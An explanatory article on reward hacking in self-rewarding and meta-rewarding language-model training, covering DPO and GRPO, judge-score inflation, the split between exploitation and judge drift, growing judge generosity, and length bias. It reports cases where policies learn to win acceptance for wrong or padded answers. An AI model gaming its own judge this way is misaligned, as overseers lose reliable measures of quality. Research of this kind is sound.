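# Reward hacking when a language model judges its own outputs in training

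## What is self-rewarding training, and what counts as hacking it?

Self-rewarding training improves a language model using the scores it gives its own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and a version in which Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, scored its own answers out of five.

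Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. A *judge* is a language model prompted to score answers. In self-rewarding training, the same model is both policy and judge. The known danger is *reward hacking*, in which the scores rise but the answers don't improve.

### Where the reward usually comes from

The usual source of reward is people. Annotators see two answers to one prompt and pick the better, and each choice yields a *preference pair*. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a network that gives any answer a number, to many thousands of such pairs. The standard fit, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

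$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the $r$ that makes the annotators' actual choices most probable. They then freeze the reward model and train the policy to score well on it.

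A language model can replace the annotators, the reward model, or both. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three formats: the judge compares two answers, grades a single answer, or grades with a reference solution in view. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in chat more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. It was much worse at judging mathematics. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, it mistook a wrong answer for a right one in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one. A judge that sees only the question and the answer is called a *reference-free judge*. Self-rewarding training mostly uses this kind, because a developer who had correct solutions could reward correctness directly.

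Cost is one reason to let a model do the judging. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people. Yuan and colleagues gave two further reasons for having the policy judge itself: human labels may limit the policy to about the level of the humans who supply them, and a frozen reward model cannot improve as the policy does. A frozen reward model can also become less accurate as the policy's answers grow less like those the reward model was trained on. Lee and colleagues call such a model "stale", and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes retraining the reward model on fresh answers for much the same reason.

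When a policy judges its own outputs, the judge is no longer frozen, because each update to the policy's writing also updates its judging. Yuan and colleagues hoped that progress in one skill would carry over to the other. But the same updates can also make the judge worse, and the loop contains no outside signal to distinguish improvement from deterioration.

### How a score changes the model

Two training methods account for most of the experiments in this area. The first, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues' loss is

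$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a fixed reference copy gives it, usually the policy before training. $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ measure how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer, on a logarithmic scale. At the start both are zero and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training moves $\Delta_w$ to +2 and $\Delta_l$ to −3, the difference times $\beta$ is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

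The DPO formula doesn't depend on who chose the winner, so if the judge marks the worse answer as better, DPO raises the worse answer's probability. The gradient also gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order to the label, so a mislabelled pair can affect the update more than a correct one that the policy has already learned.

The second method is reinforcement learning on a numerical score, commonly using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath*. The policy generates a group of answers to one question, and the judge scores each. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 become −1.0, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67, and the update makes answers with positive values more probable and the rest less probable. The original version also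 penalizes the policy for moving far from a reference model, but some later experiments leave out this penalty.

Only an answer's score relative to the others in its group matters. If the judge raised every score by the same amount, the score curve would rise but the policy would learn the same thing. Generosity towards one kind of wrong answer does affect what the policy learns, because it changes the ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 become −0.58 three times and +1.73, so a judge's slight, arbitrary preference for the fourth answer can produce a full-sized reward.

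### What counts as hacking

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the term. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing a *proxy* reward, such as a judge's score, leads to poor performance on the true reward, such as the quality of the answers. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they show that, across all possible randomized policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. So practically any judge can be hacked in principle, and the open question is whether a model will learn to do so in training.

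Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether the model's outputs must get worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the trained policy to earn less true reward than the base policy. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) counts any significant divergence between the judge's scores and those of human raters, including cases where quality merely stalls.

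The choice of standard affects which real results count as hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train small models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family on grade-school maths against judges with fixed weights. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the judge's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 66% to 78%, while true accuracy began and ended at 61%. With a 3-billion-parameter judge from Meta's Llama family, acceptance rose from 65% to 93% and accuracy fell from 61% to 44%. Both runs count as hacking by Pan and colleagues' standard, but only the second does by the stricter one.

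The broader standard suits self-rewarding training better, because a loop has already failed at its purpose if its scores rise steadily while its outputs don't improve. *Judge-score inflation* is a rise in the judge's scores that independent measures of quality do not match. The word "rise" excludes mistakes the judge was already making before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) applies this requirement strictly. It tracks the share of all outputs that are wrong answers of a given type and are accepted by the judge, and counts that type as exploited only once the share is at least five percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row.

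Detecting inflation requires a measure of quality that the judge cannot influence. For open-ended writing that means human raters, but longer answers may sway them. Lee and colleagues' trained policies wrote longer answers, so they had to check that raters still preferred those policies after a correction for length. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with an answer key. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, kept the answer key out of every prompt and training signal, and for programming tasks ran the code against hidden unit tests. Automatic checks also make mistakes, though less often. Wang reviewed 300 answers that a judge had accepted but the answer-key check had rejected, and found that the program had misread 17 of them.

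Even a sound measure can mislead under the wrong conditions. In 11 of Wang's 12 pairings of policy and judge, accuracy on the training problems rose early on, which looks like learning. In the four of these pairings that Wang checked more closely, most of the rise came from the policy's random samples settling on answers it already rated most probable. The accuracy of its most probable answers to held-out problems did not detectably improve.

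Flat accuracy is evidence of a faulty judge only if a better reward would have raised accuracy. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judge does seem to be at fault there. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no detectable gain even with this perfect reward.

### Exploitation and drift

Scores can inflate in two ways. In *exploitation of the judge*, the answers change to suit the judge's errors. In *judge drift*, the judge's standards change while the answers stay the same. The training log isn't enough to tell these apart, because each round's judge scores only that round's answers. An experimenter can distinguish them by saving the answers and the judge from two rounds, then having each judge score both sets of answers.

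Suppose a policy answers 100 problems in each of two rounds, and 40 answers are correct each time according to an answer key. The table shows how many answers the judge accepts in three invented cases.

| Invented case | Old judge, old answers | Old judge, new answers | New judge, old answers | New judge, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation only | 60 | 88 | 60 | 88 |
| Drift only | 60 | 60 | 88 | 88 |
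| Both | 60 | 75 | 68 | 88 |

The log holds only the first and last columns, so all three cases look like a rise from 60 to 88, and the middle columns are needed to distinguish them. In the mixed case, the old judge accepts 15 more of the new answers than of the old ones, and the new judge accepts 8 more of the old answers than the old judge did. The other 5 acceptances appear only when the new judge scores the new answers. A remainder like this is plausible when the same weights write and judge the answers, since an update that pushes the answers towards a certain style may also raise the judge's marks for that style. If 50 answers in the second round had been correct according to the key, part of the rise would have been deserved.

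Exploitation on its own is well documented. Zhou had Qwen3 models write answers to grade-school maths problems, judge them, and train on the results with DPO. Zhou then had the original judge, with its weights frozen, grade the wrong answers from before and after a round of training. The share it accepted, its *false-positive rate*, rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% at 8 billion and from 60% to 89% at 14 billion. The number of wrong answers hardly changed. These figures come from 128 test questions and a format that suppressed the model's reasoning and kept accuracy low, but because the judge was fixed, only a change in the answers can explain the rise. Wang's judges also had fixed weights throughout, so drift can't explain any of the inflation in those runs.

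Evidence for drift is thinner, and the best of it comes from *DRACO* (2026), which describes a method for training agents on long tasks. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged the policy, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, against lists of criteria. The researchers later gave the same judging prompts to successive checkpoints of the policy. Checkpoints from the first quarter of training marked as met 22.1% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had marked as unmet, and those from the last quarter marked 34.9% as met. The policy's own verdicts never earned it a reward in that run, so it had no direct incentive to produce work that would fool itself, and the growing leniency looks like a change in the judge.

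However, this is not a clean test, because the answers and criteria changed along with the checkpoints, the remaining failures became harder to spot, and GPT-5.4's verdicts are only another model's judgments. Having the first and last checkpoints judge the same batch of answers would have settled the question.

A judge that changes may also improve. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that adapts its judge alongside the model it trains and tests the judge after every round on the same benchmark of good and bad answers. The judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hardest pairs but fell slightly on the easy ones. *CREAM* (2024) builds a form of cross-scoring into training by comparing the current model's ranking of answers with the ranking from the previous round's model. Agreement between the two rankings suggests stability, although both can easily contain the same mistake because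 they come from versions of one model.

### What the policy and the judge share

How far each route is open depends on how closely the judge is related to the policy. From closest to most distant, the arrangements are:

- The same live weights. The policy scores its own answers, and training the policy changes the judge. This is a *live judge*, the kind that Yuan and colleagues used.
- A frozen earlier copy. Lee and colleagues trained a dialogue model on scores from the very checkpoint it had started from, and human raters preferred the result to the baseline 66% of the time.
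- Another model of the same family, such as Wang's larger Qwen2.5 judges, which probably learned from much the same data as the policy.
- A model of another family, such as Wang's judges from Llama and from OLMo, the open family of the Allen Institute for AI.

A *frozen judge* keeps the same weights while the policy trains, so training cannot make it drift. The policy can still exploit it by learning which errors the judge misses. Lee and colleagues' result shows that a model's judgment of its own work can be informative, at least for a while.

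Two calls to the same model share weights but not necessarily context, and Pan and colleagues found that whether they share context can determine whether reward hacking occurs. They had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge of college application essays over five rounds of revision, without any training. The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while human raters marked the last versions down. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which was given each essay without the history, gave scores that stayed close to the human ratings.

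The gap between the judge's scores and the humans' was statistically significant when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not when one saw more rounds than the other. So a judge's standards can shift because of what else is in its prompt, even when its weights don't change. The effect was weaker in GPT-4, and both models are now several generations old.

In training, the judge usually gets a fresh prompt containing only the question and the answer. In some set-ups, the model instead writes its grade in the same output as the answer. This allows *wireheading*, in which a system gets reward by controlling the reward signal directly.

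## How do self-rewarding and meta-rewarding loops work, and what happened to their scores?

In the original self-rewarding experiment, Llama 2 70B's win rate in chat rose with every round, while most of its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed flat or fell. Newer models have since overtaken Llama 2, but later experiments largely follow Yuan and colleagues' method.

### One round of self-rewarding training

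The loop needs a model that can already follow instructions and grade answers. Yuan and colleagues trained one on examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked answers to chat prompts. They used 3,200 top-ranked answers to teach the model to follow instructions and 1,630 examples of judging to teach it to grade. Open Assistant has rankings but no written grades, so the researchers had a version of the model write a short justification and a score for each answer. They kept only the evaluations whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

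Without these judging examples, the model's scores mostly converged on 4 out of 5, and the first round produced only 541 usable preference pairs instead of 3,964.

Training on both sets produced the first model, M1. Each round of the loop then had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
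3. The policy judges each answer three times, giving a score out of five each time. The average of the three is the answer's reward.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair. If they tie, the prompt yields no pair.
5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the new model takes over as both writer and judge.

The model trained on its own scores only twice. The first round turned M1 into M2, and the second turned M2 into M3, though Yuan and colleagues call M1, M2 and M3 three iterations.

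The judge's prompt lists five criteria, each worth one point. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering the question's basic elements in a useful way. The fourth point is for a well-organized, comprehensive answer that clearly comes from an AI assistant, and the fifth is for an engaging answer that fits the question perfectly and reflects expert knowledge. No point depends directly on whether the answer is correct.

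The wording of this rubric greatly affects how often the model's scores agree with human rankings. Before the model was trained on any judging examples, they agreed on 65.1% of pairs with this rubric and 26.6% with a multiple-choice version.

If four answers to a prompt have average scores of 4.67, 4.33, 4.00 and 3.67, the first and last become the pair, and DPO treats the last as a negative example even though the judge gave it a fairly high score. DPO also ignores the size of the gap, so a one-point difference in a single judgment counts as much as a preference shared by every judgment.

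The negative examples seem to be necessary. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model simply to imitate 11,254 of its own answers that had scored a perfect 5, it did no better than the model trained only on the human-written answers, winning 29% of comparisons against it and losing 30%.

The reward came entirely from the policy, but another company's model helped the researchers decide when to stop training and which version of the policy to keep. Every 200 training steps, they saved a checkpoint and had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare the new checkpoint's answers with those of the previous one.

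### Higher win rates, weaker test scores

The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 chat prompts. GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each prompt with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins. The table shows the win rates, the judge's agreement with human rankings, and selected test scores, all in percent.

| Measure | M1 (before the loop) | M2 (one round) | M3 (two rounds) |
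|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on nine such benchmarks. Between M1 and M3, seven scores fell, MMLU stayed level and one rose by less than a point. The researchers describe this as mostly maintaining performance. M3 did still score higher than the original Llama 2 on some benchmarks, slightly on GSM8K and by a wide margin on Natural Questions, but M1 already had these gains, and they shrank during the loop.

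They suggest that the training prompts, which resembled Open Assistant chat, had little to do with the skills these tests measure. Several of the tests also count the multiple-choice option the model finds most probable as its answer, so they don't measure what it would write. The falls aren't direct evidence of reward hacking, because the judge never scored the models' answers to these tests. But they show that a rising win rate in chat doesn't always mean a more capable model. Even within AlpacaEval 2, the win rate improved in most categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning.

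Human ratings give some support to the chat gains. Three of the researchers compared each model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the model trained only on human-written answers, without knowing which model wrote which. Later models won by wider margins, which matched GPT-4's judgments. But the test was small, the raters were judging their own study's models, and the answers had more than doubled in length, which can sway people as well as GPT-4.

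The judge's improvement looks like evidence for the hoped-for virtuous circle, since the loop contained no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the model became a better judge because it got better at following instructions in general. But the gain was small: two rounds of the loop added three points to agreement, after the human-ranked judging examples had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%.

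The agreement test also used human-written answers, so it could have missed cases where the policy's own answers exploited the judge. In their limitations, Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking "can happen within our framework, and in what circumstances". They also warned that a language model supplied both the training reward and much of the final evaluation.

### Training the judge with a meta-judge

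In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the preference pairs train the policy to write better answers, and any improvement in its judging is a by-product. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that this would stall progress or lead to reward hacking, and proposed training the judge as well. They gave the model a third role, the *meta-judge*, in which it reads two judgments of the same answer and chooses the more accurate one. The policy, judge and meta-judge share the same weights.

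The meta-rewarding researchers began with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which could already follow instructions, and first trained it on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. They then ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times with the same five-point rubric, making about 385,000 judgments per round. Averaging the 11 judgments can separate answers that a single whole-number score would leave tied, because one extra point in one judgment moves the average by 0.09.

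The averages determined the preference pairs for training the policy, much as before, with an added rule that favoured shorter answers when scores were close. The pairs for training the judge came from a second procedure:

1. For each prompt, the algorithm picks the answer whose 11 scores vary most, because that is where the judge is least certain.
2. The meta-judge compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, with the question, the answer and the rubric in view.
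3. The algorithm turns the results into Elo scores, the kind of rating that chess players have.
4. The judgments with the highest and lowest Elo scores become a preference pair, and DPO trains the model to write judgments more like the first.

Language models that compare two texts often favour one position over the other, so the meta-judge sees each pair of judgments in both orders. A win from the less favoured position also counts for more. If the first judgment wins 68% of all comparisons, a win from first place has a weight of 0.32 and a win from second place has a weight of 0.68. Adding the weights gives $B_{mn}$, the total support for judgment $m$ over judgment $n$. The Elo scores $\varepsilon$ are the values that maximize

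$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log \sigma(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n)$$

This has the same form as the standard model of human preferences, with judgments in place of answers. If one judgment wins regardless of the order in which the two are shown, its Elo score rises relative to the other's. If whichever judgment is shown first wins both times, the two results have equal weight and cancel out.

On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate of Wu and colleagues' model, adjusted for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The judging examples alone accounted for the first 2.5 points of the gain. A comparison run with the same rule on length but no judge training reached 35.5%.

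The difference between those two final results is the main evidence that the meta-judge helped, and it is not very strong. After three rounds the two runs were 0.6 points apart, and most of the final gap appeared in the fourth round, when neither run was training its judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without, and their margins of error overlap.

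GPT-4 was the evaluator on both benchmarks but was not used in training, so the policy could not learn its particular weaknesses directly. However, two language models can favor the same style, and a policy trained to score well under its own judgments may score well with GPT-4 for the same reasons.

### How the judge became more generous

The meta-judge quickly developed a strong preference for high scores. When two judgments gave the same answer different scores, it chose the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second.

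A moderate preference for the higher score could be legitimate, since a judge may underrate some answers. But a meta-judge that prefers the higher score 98% of the time is doing little more than picking the larger number, so it will rarely correct a score that was too generous.

This bias trains the judge to give higher scores. Suppose six of an answer's 11 judgments give it a 4 and five give it a 5. The meta-judge nearly always prefers a judgment that gives a 5 to one that gives a 4, so the judgment with the highest Elo score gives a 5 and the one with the lowest gives a 4. DPO then makes the model more likely to write the first judgment and less likely to write the second, whether or not the answer deserved full marks. Choosing the answers whose scores vary most makes this worse, because many of the comparisons are then between different scores.

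Wu and colleagues' algorithm corrects for the meta-judge's preference for a position, but not for its preference for high scores. None of the training pairs taught the model to act as meta-judge. Its behaviour in that role changed because all three roles share the same weights. A plausible explanation is that judgments with higher scores already won most comparisons in the first round, so the model learned to write generous judgments and then began to rate them as more accurate.

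The position bias grew too. The share of comparisons won by the judgment shown first rose from 44% to 68% overall, and from 48% to 88% when the two judgments gave the same score. The meta-judge was given each pair in both orders, so an 88% share means that, leaving ties aside, it gave contradictory verdicts on at least three-quarters of the pairs with equal scores. The weighting can stop these contradictions from favouring either judgment, but it can't recover which one was better.

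To see how this training changed the judge, Wu and colleagues had successive versions of it score answers from the original Llama 3 8B Instruct. That original model wrote seven answers to each prompt in a validation set, and each judge scored every answer 11 times. The mean score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds of training.

This is more direct evidence of judge drift than the DRACO run provides, because the answers came from a model that had not changed. It is also less surprising, because Wu and colleagues were training the judge's verdicts directly. Ordinary self-rewarding training doesn't do this, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to how far a judge would drift there.

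The trained judge also began giving scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. Wu and colleagues see a benefit in this, because the finer scores can distinguish good answers that would otherwise all receive a 5.

Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds. In the third and fourth, the model still judged its own answers but was trained only on pairs of answers. They write that the meta-judge's position bias persisted despite their corrections and hindered further improvement in the third round.

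### Did more generous scores mean worse rankings?

Only relative scores affect training, so a judge that raises every score equally does no harm until scores reach the top of the scale. If a judge adds half a point to averages of 4.9, 4.6 and 4.3 but can't go above 5, the first two answers tie at 5 and the judge can no longer rank one above the other.

Wu and colleagues list this loss of discrimination as a limitation of their method. Their tests of the judge's rankings gave less clear results. In one test, each judge ranked seven answers from the original model. GPT-4 then compared the judge's best and worst answers, and the researchers counted how often it agreed with the judge. The preprint, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also reports how well the judges agreed with human rankings of Open Assistant answers. All figures are percentages, and ties count as half.

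| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4, with judge training | 61.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| Agreement with GPT-4, without judge training | 61.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| Agreement with humans, with judge training | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Agreement with humans, without judge training | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |

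With judge training, agreement with GPT-4 dipped slightly in the first round and returned to its starting level after the second, when the mean score had already passed 4.7. Agreement with humans was also highest then. So the judge gave much higher scores without becoming detectably worse at ranking answers. A rise in a judge's average score is a warning sign, but it doesn't show on its own that the rankings have deteriorated.

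The same figures are weak evidence that judge training produced a lasting improvement. The run without judge training ended with almost the same agreement with GPT-4. Agreement with humans fell back after the second round and finished close to where it began. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because the model's answers had grown less like the human-written ones in the test.

Each judge in the GPT-4 test also chose its own pairs, so the judges were tested on different questions. A second test gave them the same 170 pairs of answers, on which GPT-4's verdict was the same whichever answer came first. Agreement started at 51.5% and rose to 57.4% for the judge with training and 53.0% for the one without it. With so few pairs, the margin of error on each figure is about seven points, and both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

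The judge's weakness makes the gains in chat harder to explain, because the policy improved by GPT-4's standards while training on rankings that GPT-4 often disagreed with. Errors in the rankings may partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, so that even a weak judge can improve the policy. Or the judge and GPT-4 may agree mainly on surface features, which the policy then learns to produce. The agreement figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

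### Later runs of the loop

Chat win rates also rose in later work on other models. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training on five models as a baseline for their own method. The table gives the models' AlpacaEval 2 win rates, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Before the loop | Best of four rounds |
|---|---|---|
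| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.86% | 3.42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.96% | 19.69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.80% | 32.91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.70% | 18.14% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.45% | 27.58% |

The smallest model barely improved, which suggests that the loop needs a policy with some initial ability to judge. The 8-billion-parameter Llama also improved slightly outside chat. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53.0% to 55.0%, and its scores on tests of science, truthfulness and programming rose by at most two points. The loop therefore does not always cause the decline that Yuan and colleagues saw on such tests.

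Wang and colleagues built the judge's training examples from GPT-4o's evaluations, keeping those that matched the existing ratings of the answers. GPT-4o also later scored the policy, so some of the gain may come from the policy learning GPT-4o's preferences through the judge.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the evaluator's family, score the preference pairs from each round. The score gap between winning and losing answers shrank ninefold during training, which left DPO less and less to learn from. When the researchers used the starting model's answers as the losers whenever those scored lower, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate reached 29.06% instead of 19.69%. A shortage of clearly worse answers seems to have partly held back the ordinary loop. The researchers did not test a meta-judge.

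*CREAM* provides a check on Yuan and colleagues' explanation for their flat test scores. If scores stayed flat because chat prompts don't exercise the right skills, training on more relevant prompts should help. The *CREAM* experiments took prompts from the training sets of the tests used for evaluation, which covered science, common sense and grade-school maths. After two rounds of self-rewarding, average accuracy rose from 80.2% to 80.7% for a Llama 3 model with about 7 billion parameters, but fell from 49.4% to 40.1% for a Llama 2 model of similar size.

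Accuracy did rise when the researchers replaced the model's own scores with those of a separate reward model and improved these using the tests' correct answers. Llama 3 reached 82.1% and Llama 2 reached 59.4%. Both models therefore had room to improve, and the obstacle, at least on these prompts, was the model's own reward.

For that reward, the researchers ranked answers by how much more probable the current model made them than the initial model did. They didn't use rubric scores because they thought that models of this size couldn't reliably follow a judging prompt. When they did try one, performance began to fall in the first round.

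Even with the probability-based reward, the rankings were unstable. *CREAM* compared how Llama 3 models from successive rounds ranked the same five answers to each prompt. The two models chose the same best and worst answers for 3% of prompts in the first comparison and 12% in the second. Random rankings would agree on both answers 5% of the time. Many of the preference pairs must therefore have depended on which round's model ranked the answers.

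Some of the theory of self-rewarding also concerns a different kind of reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)$$

An answer that is twice as probable as another under the model gets a reward 0.69 higher. Training on this reward, which involves no written verdict, makes the model more confident in answers it already favours. A guarantee for such a loop doesn't apply to one where a judge scores answers with a rubric, because the judge can give high marks to an answer the model would rarely write.

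Loops that do use a judging prompt have remained weak at mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at it, and proposes that the judge assess each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In Zhou's maths experiments, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%.

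## Why do outputs grow longer, and does length control stop it?

Outputs grow longer when the judge slightly prefers long answers, because training applies that preference across thousands of pairs and each round starts from the longer answers of the last. In Yuan and colleagues' original self-rewarding experiment, the average length of answers to AlpacaEval prompts grew from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552 (probably characters) across the successive models M1, M2 and M3. Later methods kept length roughly steady, but a judge can still accept short, bad answers.

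### How a small preference builds up

When the answers to a prompt are about equally good, a judge's slight bias toward length can decide which one wins the preference pair, and DPO gives a narrow win as much weight as a clear one. Other differences between winners and losers vary from prompt to prompt and partly cancel out, but the winners tend to be consistently longer, so the policy learns to write longer answers.

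In the next round, the policy's answers are longer on average, and the judge again tends to favour the longest. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, average answer length rose by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second.

Their rubric did little to discourage this. A response can earn the fourth point without being fully concise, and only the fifth point requires it to leave out extraneous information.

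Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, measured the length difference within preference pairs. Their method, DICE, starts with a model already trained with DPO and uses no judging prompt. It scores each answer by how much more probable DPO has made that answer. When the model ranked 16 of its own answers to each prompt this way, the preferred answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. The researchers suspect that the original preference labels favoured long answers and that the model learned this from them.

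The strength of the preference for longer answers depends on the judge. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs needed no correction for length when a model scored answers with Yuan and colleagues' rubric instead.

### Separating length from quality in the win rate

M3 beat GPT-4 Turbo more often than M1 did, but it also wrote much longer answers, which the evaluator, GPT-4, tends to prefer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much length affects win rates by prompting the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows two models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers, in percent.

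| Model and measure | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw win rate | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, raw win rate | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raised its raw win rate by 8.7 points. Yuan and colleagues' model gained 10.5 points over two rounds of training, so length could account for much of that gain.

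The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the evaluator's preferences:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general quality of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The last term accounts for how hard each prompt is. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length matters less.

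The researchers remove the effect of length by setting the middle term to zero, then average the predicted probabilities over all the prompts. Suppose the other terms add up to −1.2, $\phi$ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The middle term is then 0.61, and the model's predicted chance of winning is 36%. Without that term, the chance falls to 23%.

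Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. However, people can also favour longer answers, so agreement with their votes doesn't prove that the correction isolates quality.

The regression also requires both long and short answers from a model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a policy has learned to write long answers to everything, the data may not show how it would perform with shorter ones. This is a particular problem for self-rewarding training, which can produce such a policy.

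A model's raw win rate can rise during training while its length-controlled win rate falls. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model for three rounds, prompting it to judge its own answers. Its raw win rate rose from 15.5% to 19.8%, while its length-controlled rate fell from 18.2% to 16.9%. This suggests that the answers grew longer, although the researchers had found no need to correct this judge's pairs for length.

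### Choosing shorter winners

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tries to limit length when it selects preference pairs. It treats all answers with scores near the top as equally good and chooses the shortest, even if another scored higher. Among the answers with scores near the bottom, it rejects the longest.

A number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets how near is near enough, as a fraction of the range between the highest score $S_{\max}$ and the lowest $S_{\min}$. The winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ must satisfy

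$$S(y_w)\ge(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min},\qquad S(y_l)\le(1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}$$

Here are four invented answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Average score | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 2,600 |
| B | 4.4 | 1,700 |
| C | 3.8 | 2,300 |
| D | 3.6 | 1,200 |

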